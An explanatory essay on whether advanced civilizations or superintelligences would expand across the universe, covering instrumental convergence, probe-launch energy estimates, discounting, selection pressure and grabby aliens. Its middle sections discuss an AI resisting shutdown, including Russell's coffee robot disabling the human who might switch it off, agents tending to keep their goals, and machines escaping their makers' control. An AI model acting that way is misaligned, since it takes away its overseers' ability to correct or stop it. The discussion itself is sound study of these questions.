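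The agent keeps testing only because it wants nothing else and the tests use up nothing it cares about. If it also cared very slightly about saving energy, it would stop after a few tests. Evolved beings care about many things, so they are unlikely to fill a galaxy with machines that inspect paperclips.

Bostrom's prediction of unlimited expansion is about a singleton, a single decision-maker with no serious rivals. He expects many possible singletons to send probes in every direction until the accelerating expansion of the universe carries the remaining galaxies out of reach. Distant resources may not be worth pursuing for an agent that needs a lot of material and energy to send probes, and an agent that starts late may find that others already hold them.

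He also lists reasons a singleton might choose not to develop a technology. It might have no use for the technology, or have promised not to develop it. It might also fear that the technology would help rebels or make the singleton's collapse more dangerous. This fear applies well to interstellar probes, because a government whose orders take decades to arrive would struggle to control a distant colony.

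### What a launch would take

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate the energy and time a civilization would need to send probes to every galaxy it could reach. They consider technologies that don't exist yet but are compatible with known physics. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and to automate any task they can perform.

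An acorn can weigh as little as a gram, and it grows into a tree that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore think that a replicator, the part of the probe that copies itself, might weigh only 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Their upper limit is 500 tons, the weight of the replicator in a detailed 1980 design.

The energy would come from the Sun. Machines would dismantle Mercury and turn about half of it into a swarm of solar collectors. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to mine material for more collectors, which would supply power for more mining. Because this growth is exponential, they would finish dismantling the planet in about 31 years, even if processing each batch took five years.

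Fixed launchers would then fire the probes, which would carry rockets only for slowing down. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the swarm captures a third of the Sun's output and the launchers waste half of what they receive. They allow two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, because a collision with a speck of dust could destroy a probe. The last two columns show how long the launchers would need the swarm's entire output.

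| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Time with 30-gram replicators | Time with 500-ton replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

On arrival, each replicator would build its own swarm and launch probes to the surrounding stars. Two or three generations of replicators could cover nearly every reachable star.

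Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. If intergalactic space contained ten times as many large dust particles, probes would have trouble getting beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. They also assume a working replicator, which may be the hardest part. But if replicators are possible, the estimate leaves a wide margin for error. Even if the energy requirement were a thousand times higher, the six hours would become only about eight months.

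### How long the payoff takes

A launch that takes few resources may still not be worthwhile if the payoff comes very late. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts the future exponentially, so each year of delay reduces a benefit's present value by the same fraction. Because nothing travels faster than light, the agent's resources can grow only polynomially, roughly with the volume of an expanding sphere. Exponential discounting eventually outpaces polynomial growth, which seems to imply that further expansion must at some point stop being worthwhile.

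Bostrom replies that the agent discounts the cost of a future launch as well. Suppose that a launch $t$ years from now will cost $C$ when it happens and bring a payoff $V$ after a further delay of $d$ years. If the agent's discount rate is $r$, the launch is worthwhile today when

$$V e^{-r(t+d)} > C e^{-rt}$$

Dividing both sides by $e^{-rt}$ gives

$$V e^{-rd} > C$$

The launch date $t$ has dropped out. If a launch is worthwhile now, the same launch will be worthwhile in a hundred million years.

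But the delay $d$ remains. Bostrom mentions only "a constant factor", and this factor can be enormous. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a 40-year trip to a nearby star multiplies the payoff by $e^{-0.4}$, or about 0.67, so the payoff has to be about one and a half times the cost. A 10,000-year voyage multiplies it by $e^{-100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, so the payoff has to be about $3 \times 10^{43}$ times the cost. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the visible universe has about $5 \times 10^{22}$ stars. Even if one voyage delivered all of them, each star would have to be worth about $5 \times 10^{20}$ launches.

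Rearranging the condition gives the highest discount rate at which a launch is worthwhile:

$$r < \frac{\ln(V/C)}{d}$$

If a voyage yields a million times the resources put into it, a 10,000-year trip is worthwhile at discount rates below about 0.14% a year. Reaching Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would take about 2.5 million years at close to the speed of light, and would be worthwhile only at rates below about 0.0006% a year. Armstrong and Sandberg's launches would therefore appeal only to an extremely patient civilization, however little energy they took.

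An impatient species could still spread a long way in short hops. Each colony would face the same choice the home planet did, and would make the same decision whatever the launch date. After 250 hops of 40 years each, the settlers would be 10,000 years of travel from home, even though nobody at the start would have thought the whole journey worth making.

The delay also depends on where the agent wants the benefit. A species that values thriving colonies gets what it wants when the colonies thrive, but Bostrom's agent that cares only about its home planet has to wait for something useful to come back, which could double the travel time.

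Impatience may also be an inherited trait, since an animal that could die tomorrow often does better to eat today. If so, a being that shed its inherited motives might lose its impatience along with its urge to expand. With a lower discount rate, it could find voyages worthwhile that its ancestors would have rejected.

### The robot that fetches coffee

In an interview with Vanity Fair, Russell argued that machines would resist being switched off because a robot told to fetch coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". LeCun and Zador's 2019 article against fearing machines led to a public exchange with Russell and others, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces.

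Russell described a simple decision problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best solution includes pressing the button, even if the robot has no hatred or desire for power. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

LeCun gave five answers:

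- The robot's reason to survive disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and people can then turn it off.
- Only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- Designers could add new terms to the objective when they noticed bad behaviour, much as education and laws shape what people want.
- Even a superintelligent machine would be open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a much more intelligent human.
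- A second machine that specialised in stopping the first would win if it had similar computing power.

He compared Russell's worry to warning that cars without brakes would kill people. Zador added that killing humans is risky because they retaliate. Russell replied that Zador was changing the problem. Zador then compared Russell's solution to solving $X + Y = 4$ with 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural choice. Russell answered the point about foolish designers by citing LeCun's remark that Facebook no longer maximized clicks, which he took as proof that capable people had given a powerful system the wrong objective.

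Most of LeCun's answers are about what sensible engineers would build, so they don't dispute the logic of Russell's example. They are also of little use for predicting what evolved civilizations would do, since no engineer chose their goals. His point about the delivered coffee is more useful, because it implies that an agent no longer needs resources for a goal it has achieved. Bostrom's paperclip inspector is an exception, but only because it keeps doubting that it has succeeded and loses nothing by checking again.

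LeCun also argued that instrumental goals motivate much more weakly than built-in ones, because otherwise it would be hard to explain why non-social animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate one another. But an orangutan that lives mostly alone has little to gain from ruling other orangutans, so Bostrom's view doesn't imply that it would try. How strongly an instrumental goal motivates an agent should depend on how much it expects to gain.

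### Useful to have and rational to pursue

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that Bostrom is wrong to infer that agents will probably pursue resources just because resources would be useful to have. A billion dollars would help most people to get what they want, but few people try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail.

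Some people reply that acquiring resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know what the drawbacks are without knowing the agent's desires. Humans may think six hours of sunlight is very little to use up, but an agent that hated to see anyone dismantle a planet would see a large drawback in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan.

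To test the thesis without assuming particular desires, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia. A "world" $W$ is a complete way things might turn out, including what Sia does. $D(W)$ measures how much she wants that world, and $P_A(W)$ is its probability if she performs act $A$. She chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of $D(W)$ weighted by $P_A(W)$.

Gallow draws Sia's desires at random, subject to three conditions. No world has a higher expected value than any other. Each world's value is as likely to be a given amount above that expected value as the same amount below it. Knowing how much Sia likes one world gives no information about how much she likes another.

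So Sia is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. If she has to choose between harvesting a star and leaving it alone, she is equally likely to prefer either. But when she has more than two options or makes a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases.

One is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the values of the worlds follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is

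$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

The value of an act that leads to one world for certain has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If an act is equally likely to lead to any of four worlds, the standard deviation is $\sigma/2$, because good and bad outcomes partly cancel out. The predictable act is therefore more likely to be the best option and more likely to be the worst. The effect can be modest. In one illustration, Sia's probabilities of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

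Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and later choose between $a$ and $b$, or adopt new desires that will make her choose $a$. Keeping them lets her get whichever of two results she now prefers, while changing them leads to a single third result. If the values of the three results are drawn independently from the same distribution, then two times out of three the best result is one she can reach by keeping her desires.

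The third bias is towards keeping options open. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait to see tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes, the first has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will usually wait.

Gallow finds no bias towards acquiring resources as such or towards survival. He illustrates the point about survival with a game in which Sia can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives a round, she gets the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so a randomly selected Sia may well prefer it. Gallow also stresses that a bias can make an act more likely than its alternatives without making it likely.

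### Whether more resources mean more options

The obvious reply is that the decisions Gallow analyzes don't include the kind of action in dispute. Sia chooses prizes and alters her desires, but never acquires a tool or a power station that would change what she can do next. His result about pairs of acts also applies to pairs of complete plans, but the dispute is about how the best plan is likely to begin.

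Suppose Sia can stay with one star and choose among 10 outcomes, or harvest a second star and choose among 100 others. If we compare one outcome from each set, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, as Gallow proves. But the best of all 110 outcomes will be in the larger set 100 times out of 110, so if Sia can pick any outcome with certainty, she will harvest the second star about 91% of the time.

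Gallow could accept this example, because the star is attractive only for the options it brings, and he finds a bias towards options. The bias he also finds towards predictable acts might favour leaving the star alone, since an attempt to harvest it could go wrong. His results don't determine which bias would be stronger in a realistic case. Still, extra energy usually adds options, because an agent with a second star can choose whether to use it.

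Random desires are also a poor model of real goals. Under Gallow's conditions, Sia could love a world with 1,000 paperclips and hate one with 1,001. Agents with recognizable goals usually value similar outcomes similarly. An agent that wants more paperclips will consistently have a use for more metal, while one that wants an undisturbed galaxy will have a reason to leave the metal alone. Gallow concludes that people need evidence about what AI systems will want. They also need evidence about what alien civilizations would want.

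Other researchers have tried to prove that agents with most goals would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem in 2021, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains and criticises it. An agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward $R(s)$ in each state $s$. It multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is less than 1. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

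$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E\!\left[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V_R^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent could obtain from state $s$ onward, and $E$ averages over the reward functions it might have. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A state has a lot of power if an agent there could do well under many different reward functions.

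The theorem compares states by shuffling the rewards. If an agent can do everything from one state that it can do from another, apart from a change of labels, then the first state has more power than the second under at least as many shuffles as it has less. A related result is that moving towards more options tends to be the best choice. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 3 for shutting down and at most 2 for anything else. It will shut down, but if we swap that 3 with the reward for a state in a nearby room, it will go to the room instead. Since shutdown is one state and the rooms contain several, most shuffles favour staying on. The same reasoning seems to favour a galaxy over a single planet.

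Thorstad replies with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. In each state it might count sheep. If Dreamland replaces shutdown and has enough states, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour Dreamland. One could object that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-filled state and another, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, which weakens the original argument too. Ćirković's City-State could have its own Dreamland, with countless virtual worlds in computers around one star. A galaxy of computers could hold more, but that gives the inhabitants a reason to expand only if they care about the difference.

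Thorstad also objects that agents don't get their values by having rewards shuffled. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on these acts would turn him into a robber, but this doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of shuffles that favour crime without making him any more dangerous. Evolution and upbringing don't shuffle values, and they might make a desire for more territory far more or far less likely than a random draw would.

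Thorstad separates three claims that people often combine: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. This is a good objection to the claim that most intelligent agents would conquer their neighbours. It is much weaker against the claim that they would settle lifeless stars, because that need not involve taking anything from anyone.

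### How much is enough

An act is usually said to "promote" a goal if it makes success more likely, but this doesn't specify what the act is being compared with. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the comparison should always be with a particular alternative. For example, whatever a man called Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. This is a reason to fear Brett only if he is likely to face that choice.

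The same problem affects claims about resources. Having extreme amounts promotes almost any goal better than having none, but agents can usually acquire a moderate amount, and many goals need no more than that. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Someone who wants to be middle class would fail by becoming too rich.

Sharadin grants that open-ended goals seem different. An agent calculating more and more digits of pi, for example, would always find more computers useful. Even so, *pursuing* extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in worse ways, so it might not improve the agent's prospects. And nobody has shown that most of the goals a superintelligence might have are open-ended.

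On another account that Sharadin discusses, an act promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. An agent that wants to count every grain of sand on a beach promotes its goal each time it counts one more, but someone with a million dollars who wants a stick of gum gets no closer to having it by gaining another dollar. Taken alone, this account is too strict. Buying a train ticket is a sensible step toward visiting a city, even though it doesn't bring a traveler who is still at home any closer to the city. Sharadin notes that defenders usually combine this account with one based on probability.

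Bostrom could answer the gum example as he does the paperclip example, by arguing that a million dollars might make success very slightly more likely, perhaps because it could pay for a second shop in case the first was closed. The question is then whether such tiny gains are worth pursuing, which depends on how quickly extra resources stop being useful for the goal.

How much a civilization gains from settling one more star depends on its goal. If it wants as many happy lives as possible, the thousandth star may be worth as much as the first, and it would carry on until it ran out of reachable stars or the delays became too long. If it wants to protect something, and each star halves the remaining risk, then the first star removes half of the original risk, the tenth about a thousandth, and the thousandth about $10^{-301}$. For this civilization, almost any drawback to settling another star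 would be enough reason to stop.

### Goals that forbid expansion

Some goals conflict directly with using more resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. A civilization might also value untouched nature and regard every settled planet as a loss. Expanding would give it more energy to do other things, but that wouldn't make up for destroying what it values.

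Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that even a civilization with no wish to use other galaxies might fill them with "police probes" to stop its own dissidents, or aliens, from settling there. The probes could stay hidden and leave almost everything as they found it.

Whether a nature-loving civilization would expand depends on exactly what it wants. If it wants no one to disturb the stars, it has a reason to send guards, provided the guards do less damage than the settlers they keep out. If it wants only to avoid disturbing the stars itself, it will stay at home, much as some pacifists refuse to fight even to prevent a larger war.

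### When expansion is worthwhile

Expansion is therefore useful for many goals, but how useful it is varies a great deal:

| Final goal | Use for distant stars | What could keep the agent at home |
|---|---|---|
| As many happy lives or as much computing as possible | Each star adds about as much as the last | Impatience, or the lack of cheap probes |
| The safety of one planet | Backups and defences, with falling returns | Long return journeys, or colonies that might become enemies |
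| Exactly 32 paperclips | More tests | Almost any other concern |
| A cup of coffee this morning | None | The deadline |
| A universe that nobody disturbs | Bases for guards | Damage by the guards |
| Never disturbing nature oneself | None | The goal itself |

None of these uses depends on an inherited urge, so premise 5 is false for patient beings with open-ended goals, if probes take few of their resources to build and they have no strong objection to using them. The premise could be true of beings that want only a comfortable life for a fixed population, once they have taken the precautions they think worthwhile.

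Rivals can either weaken or strengthen the case for expansion. If others already hold the nearby stars and will defend them, expanding may do a civilization more harm than good, and both sides may do better by agreeing to share. If the stars are empty but a rival might reach them later, a civilization has a reason to go first, even if it has little use for them. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that each side could see its own probes as defensive and the other side's as an attack. Bostrom says that nobody yet fully understands how a superintelligence should act when it doesn't know whether it has powerful rivals, and that this uncertainty could substantially qualify his own examples.

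## The view that selection favours expansion whatever minds prefer

On this view, what happens to the stars depends more on which minds multiply than on what minds usually want. Even if most advanced beings wanted nothing beyond their own star, expansionists could still end up with most of the other stars.

Ćirković expects a civilization to lose its motive to expand when it stops being biological, because natural selection no longer maintains that motive. But selection can act on things other than genes. It requires that things differ in how much they spread, that they are copied, and that the copies keep whatever made the originals spread. The better spreaders then become more numerous. Chain letters meet these conditions. People copy letters containing threats of bad luck more often than letters containing polite requests, so threats become common, even though letters have no desires and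 hardly anyone likes receiving them. Uploaded minds, robots, companies and religious orders can also vary, persist and make copies of themselves.

### A toy population

Imagine 100 groups that each hold one unit of territory. Ninety-nine are content with what they have. The other doubles its holdings every period by settling empty land, so after $t$ periods its share of all settled territory is

$$\frac{2^t}{99 + 2^t}$$

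After ten periods, the expanding civilization holds 1,024 of 1,123 units of land, or about 91%. The other 99 civilizations still prefer to stay at home, and none has lost any land. The claim that advanced civilizations don't expand could therefore be true of 99% of civilizations but describe less than a tenth of the settled universe.

Slower growth only delays this result, as long as empty land remains. If the expanding group grew by 10% per period, it would hold under 3% of the territory after ten periods, more than half after 50 and about 99% after 100.

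In the model, expansionists never lose interest. If a fraction $m$ of the expanding units permanently stop expanding after each doubling, the number still expanding multiplies by $2(1-m)$ each period. When a quarter stop each time, that number still grows by half. When exactly half stop, it stays the same, and when more than half stop, it shrinks until none are left. So premise 4, the claim that beings lose the urge to expand once they recognize where it came from, could defeat selection, but only if they lose the urge faster than they spread. If losing it usually took a million years and each colony founded another within a thousand, the loss would come too late to stop the expansion.

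Selection could also act on the tendency to give up expansion after reflection. If some lineages were less inclined to examine their motives, or examined them and didn't care, they would keep expanding while the others stopped. Their descendants would gradually fill the settled universe.

### Hanson's wave of colonists

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson works out how settlers at the front of a long wave of colonization would behave. He assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies make their own decisions, that an empty star belongs to whoever arrives first, and that technology has stopped improving. He ignores differences in what it takes to defend a star.

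Let $N$ be the number of probes that a colony launches, and $A$ the number that must set out for one to survive the journey on average. Each colony at the front then founds

$$G = \frac{N}{A}$$

new colonies on average. Suppose $G$ is 2. Some colonists could launch a little earlier, or aim a little further, and accept a lower $G$ in return. As long as it stayed above 1, their descendants would multiply ahead of everyone else and become the new front. This can go on until nobody can move faster without dying out, which happens when $G$ has fallen to 1. A colony might then launch a million probes, of which only one would survive to found another colony.

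The colonists at the front don't have to enjoy living like this. Some might prefer to spend a thousand years on music, but any who did so would fall behind the front. Hanson makes the same point in *The Great Filter*, where colonists who travel too slowly, stay too long in one place or choose not to replicate end up outnumbered.

The model predicts that few colonists should remain behind the front. Those who do should be hurrying to catch up, so they would have little interest in slow projects such as enclosing a star. A wave could pass through and leave a quiet region with vast unused resources, although the resources that support the fastest growth should be missing. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested on a mailing list that competition might leave the interior relatively untouched. Hanson (1998) doubted that it would remain so for long, but agreed that a wave might have passed Earth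 without staying.

Selection of this kind takes many generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances and so go through many generations, while probes that fly directly to distant galaxies go through few. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, two or three generations of replicators settle almost a whole galaxy. That would leave little time for values to change, so the galaxy would mostly reflect the wishes of whoever launched the first probes.

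Selection might also favour restraint. Hanson quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who thought that only civilizations that replaced material growth with non-material goals would survive the limits of their home systems. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilizations would destroy themselves soon after inventing apocalyptic weapons. Their argument is reasonable for conquerors, but a peaceful species could still want to settle lifeless worlds. The danger would also fall once a species had spread to several stars, because a war around one of them would no longer kill everyone.

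### How much values would differ

Jim Buhler generalizes Hanson's idea in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*. Some values encourage expansion more than others, so, other things being equal, the civilizations with the most territory will tend to have values that encourage expansion. Buhler considers this trivially true but is unsure how strong the effect is.

Selection can operate within a civilization, as its more expansionist members gain resources, and between civilizations, as some take more territory than others. Buhler expects selection within civilizations to be much stronger, unless a civilization permanently fixes its values early on. In that case, only selection between civilizations would remain.

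However, agents with different final goals may expand equally fast. Buhler cites Carl Shulman's comparison of "Eudaimonians", who want the universe to contain many people with rich, happy lives, with "Locusts", who only want to spread. The Eudaimonians could expand as fast as the Locusts and build their happy societies afterwards. If so, selection would do little to favour the Locusts' final goal over the Eudaimonians', but the stars would be colonised either way. Beings who want the stars left undisturbed couldn't use this strategy, because expanding would destroy what they value.

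A commenter on the thesis added that physics may limit the advantage of being greedier. If good engines are easy to build, even slightly expansionist civilizations will travel at close to the speed of light. A civilization that expands in every direction at 99% of light speed fills only about 3% more space than one that expands at 98% for the same time, because $(0.99/0.98)^3 \approx 1.03$. That 3% advantage stays constant over time, whereas small differences in growth compound in the toy population. A small lead matters more when both civilizations are racing for the same star and the first to arrive keeps it.

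Another commenter doubted that the pressure within our own civilization is strong, because selection needs many different agents competing over a long period, and the people now competing to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more acquisitive than average. Buhler replied that a space race hasn't begun, so its effects wouldn't be visible yet. A third commenter suggested that AI could partly undo earlier selection, since a machine that escaped its makers' control might have values quite unlike theirs. An inherited drive to expand could then disappear, at least until selection began again among the machines' copies.

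### Whether selection limits which goals can last

The philosopher Nick Land goes further and concludes that selection undermines the orthogonality thesis itself. He thinks the means that Omohundro expects most AI systems to pursue, such as survival, efficiency and resources, are the only final goals that matter in the long run. He argues that nature has only ever produced final goals by exaggerating useful means. Above all, he expects minds to value their own intelligence, because a mind that improves itself without restriction will outcompete one that has to serve some outside goal.

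*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, argues that a paperclip maximizer would be at a disadvantage in competition with minds that sought power directly, because it would have to redefine "paperclip" for each new theory of physics. The essay predicts that the winners would value intelligence for its own sake, but not that they would be kind to humans. If this is right, advanced minds would change their goals but still want more matter and energy, since both help them think.

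One commenter replied that the strong orthogonality thesis concerns what a skilled designer could build in a universe without competitors. The commenter considered it obviously false that competition is equally likely to produce every goal, and said the thesis was never meant to imply this. The reply defends the possibility and no-penalty versions of the thesis well, but it concedes Land's point against the no-correlation version, which holds that a mind's intelligence is no evidence of what it wants.

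The disadvantage to the paperclip maximizer might also be tiny. While the race lasts, energy and computers are as useful to it as to its rivals, and it can postpone the question of what counts as a paperclip. But postponing is dangerous, because selection does nothing to preserve a goal that makes no difference to behaviour for a million years. Copies that lost the goal through an error would compete just as well, so the maximizer would need a reliable way to detect and correct such errors.

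Other commenters questioned where Land's argument leads, since there are many kinds of intelligence and endless branches of mathematics, and minds that all valued "more intelligence" could still do very different things with a galaxy. The essay also calls it hard to believe that a mind could conquer everything without noticing that its goal was an accident of training. A commenter answered that the mind would notice and not care, just as people know that evolution shaped their values and still care about them. This reply applies equally to premise 4, because selection favours goals that help a mind to last or spread, and a goal that began as an accident can do that as well as any other.

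### What would stop selection

Robert Bradbury, who wrote with Ćirković about cold computing, proposed that advanced life comes to prefer invisibility and loses its wish to spread. Hanson (2003) replied that Bradbury was projecting his own desires onto other beings, and that evolution would continue "short of a unified control over the universe".

That exception is a singleton, which could forbid expansion or allow it only on its own terms. Hanson (2008) writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body, and creatures within a tribe, but they compete on larger scales. A body usually stops its cells from multiplying without limit, but this control can fail, as it does in cancer. A singleton would have similar trouble controlling distant colonies, because its orders would take so long to arrive. It would do best to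 establish control before the first launch, because a probe travelling near light speed is very hard to catch.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that even a singleton would not escape selection pressure. It would still have to correct errors, supervise its descendants and deal with surprises. If it stagnated, it would break up, as the British Empire did, and its parts would compete again. A commenter answered that the largest organizations have controlled a growing share of Earth's resources, and that a stable singleton might exist before anyone leaves for other stars. Past empires also ruled people who could disagree and rebel, which might not be a problem for a singleton made of exact copies of one mind.

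Rivals could instead agree to leave most stars alone, but each would be tempted to cheat, especially if everyone else kept the agreement. They would need to detect and punish any launch. Hanson thinks property rights in empty stars would be particularly hard to enforce against probes moving at a large fraction of light speed. Rivals could station guards at every star in advance, like Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes. That would stop settlers from competing, but the guards themselves would have spread across the galaxy.

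Stable goals would stop selection within a civilization by removing variation. If every colony kept its founders' values exactly, no colony could become more expansionist than the rest, and the civilization would never reverse its decision to expand or stay at home. But more expansionist civilizations could still take more territory than others.

If defending a star is much easier than capturing one, civilizations that stay at home can survive beside powerful neighbours. The 99 contented groups in the toy population survive this way, keeping the same land while their share shrinks. Expansionists would still fill the empty stars. If attack is easier than defence, even a contented civilization may have to expand to keep what it has.

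### The silent sky

If selection works as Hanson describes and civilizations are common, some of them should have reached us by now. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after Enrico Fermi's question, "Where is everyone?" In 1975, the astronomer Michael Hart calculated that a frontier moving at a tenth of light speed, without pausing, would cross most of the Galaxy in about 650,000 years, a small fraction of the roughly 10 billion years that the Galaxy's disc has existed. Hart concluded that humans are probably alone in the Galaxy.

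Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, reject Hart's assumption that civilizations keep growing exponentially. They argue that fast growth on Earth tends to exhaust the resources it depends on. Some human societies, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, have not grown exponentially, and world population growth is slowing. If other civilizations face similar limits, those that grow fast will either collapse or slow down. Our failure to observe other civilizations would then rule out lasting, rapid expansion, but not slow-growing civilizations or the survivors of collapsed ones. Haqq-Misra and Baum note that a slow-growing civilization could still send out small probes, and suggest searching the Solar System for them.

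The first paper of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* argues that many explanations of this kind rest on a "monocultural fallacy", which takes behaviour that is plausible for one civilization and applies it to every civilization throughout its history. In Hart's example, a lack of interest in travel might explain why the inhabitants of Vega III didn't visit Earth in 600,000 BC, but not why their descendants didn't come a thousand years later, or why nobody came from Procyon IV.

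Suppose that each civilization has a 99% chance of giving up expansion permanently, and that these chances are independent. The chance that all of them give it up is about 90% if there are ten civilizations, 37% if there are 100, and 1 in 23,000 if there are 1,000. So giving up expansion can explain why we see no signs of other civilizations only if almost all of them do it or if there are few of them, in which case their rarity is much of the explanation.

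Someone who thinks that intelligent beings outgrow expansion can reasonably reply that each species' chance of showing restraint may not be independent of the others'. If restraint came from local customs, it would be a remarkable coincidence for 1,000 species to share it. But if it came from something any intelligent being would discover, such as a moral truth or a fact about its own motives, they could all reach it for the same reason. The earlier objections to those arguments would then matter a great deal, because even a rare exception could fill the galaxy.

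The argument from sustainability has a different gap. It shows that exponential growth must end, because a civilization can't spread faster than light, but not that expansion must stop. If the volume a civilization needs grows by 1% a year, the edge of its territory would have to move at light speed once it was about 300 light years from the centre. At that point it could run short of resources and collapse, but it could also keep expanding at a steady speed. The first *Ĝ* paper estimates that even slow settlers would fill the Galaxy in less than a billion years.

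Our own Galaxy is also a biased sample. If earlier settlers had taken over Earth, humans would probably never have evolved. Our existence doesn't depend on whether other galaxies are empty, so they provide a fairer test.

### Grabby aliens

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model the civilizations that expand. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a fixed speed common to all such civilizations, visibly changes the regions it controls, prevents others from arising there, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it. Quiet civilizations may also exist, but they control little of the universe.

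The argument begins with the observation that humanity seems to have appeared early. If life must pass through $n$ very unlikely steps, such as the origin of cells, before it produces a civilization, then the chance that a planet completes them all within a time $T$ is proportional to $T^n$. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate of this power and consider 3 to 12 plausible. If $n$ is 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Some dim stars will shine for trillions of years, so most civilizations should arise around them in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues explain why humans came so early by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, leaving no room for latecomers.

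Hanson and colleagues' model of grabby civilizations has three parameters. Earth's history gives a rough value for the power $n$. They estimate how often grabby civilizations arise by treating humanity's present date as a typical date for one to begin. They infer the speed of expansion from the fact that we see none. If a civilization a billion light years away expanded towards us at half the speed of light, we could see it for a billion years before it arrived. At 90% of light speed, we could see it for only about 110 million years. (Both figures ignore the expansion of space.) So if grabby civilizations exist, they probably expand very fast.

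Under these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, although light from most of that territory hasn't reached us. Each will eventually control between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity's descendants expand too, they could meet another such civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

The model also implies that, if quiet civilizations last a million years on average, we should expect our Galaxy to have ever contained another one only if fewer than about 1 in 10,000 become grabby. For us to expect another to be active here now, the chance would have to be below about 1 in 10 million. Someone who thinks almost all civilizations outgrow expansion can accept such low numbers, but the universe is large enough for very rare exceptions to control much of it.

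Moore (2022), who reviewed the paper for Centauri Dreams, considers this a major advance over explanations that require every alien species to behave alike. One of his readers objected that the model's aliens behave like European colonial powers. Another replied that the model covers only aliens that expand, whether or not they are typical. That answers the objection unless expanding civilizations are so rare that none ever arises.

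### Whether fast expansion would be visible

The philosophers Simon Friederich and Sylvia Wenmackers dispute the inference from our earliness. They compare it to the Doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably end soon, because otherwise we would be surprisingly early among all humans who will ever exist. Both arguments require us to imagine knowing the history of the universe but not our own place in it, and then to judge how likely each hypothesis is from that position. Friederich and Wenmackers see no clear way to do this. They also show that the same style of reasoning can count against the existence of grabby aliens. If such aliens will fill the universe for billions of years, a typical observer should belong to one of their civilizations, but we don't.

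They add that the scenario requires the dominant civilizations to expand fast, last almost indefinitely, change their territory visibly, prevent newcomers and arise at the rate the model assumes. If, for illustration, each of these five properties had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all five would be about 3%. However, the properties may be linked, since a civilization that reshapes its whole territory would probably also prevent newcomers.

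Friederich and Wenmackers's most important objection is that fast expanders might be hard to see. Enclosing stars takes time and could slow a civilization down, and small probes may need only the fuel they find on planets. A conspicuous civilization might also attract enemies or ruin its chances of sharing territory with a neighbour. Selection could therefore favour fast expansion that leaves few visible traces. Friederich and Wenmackers call these ideas highly speculative, but no more so than the reasons for expecting expansion to be visible. If they are right, the searches for alien engineering can't rule out that expansion is common.

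### Searches for large-scale engineering

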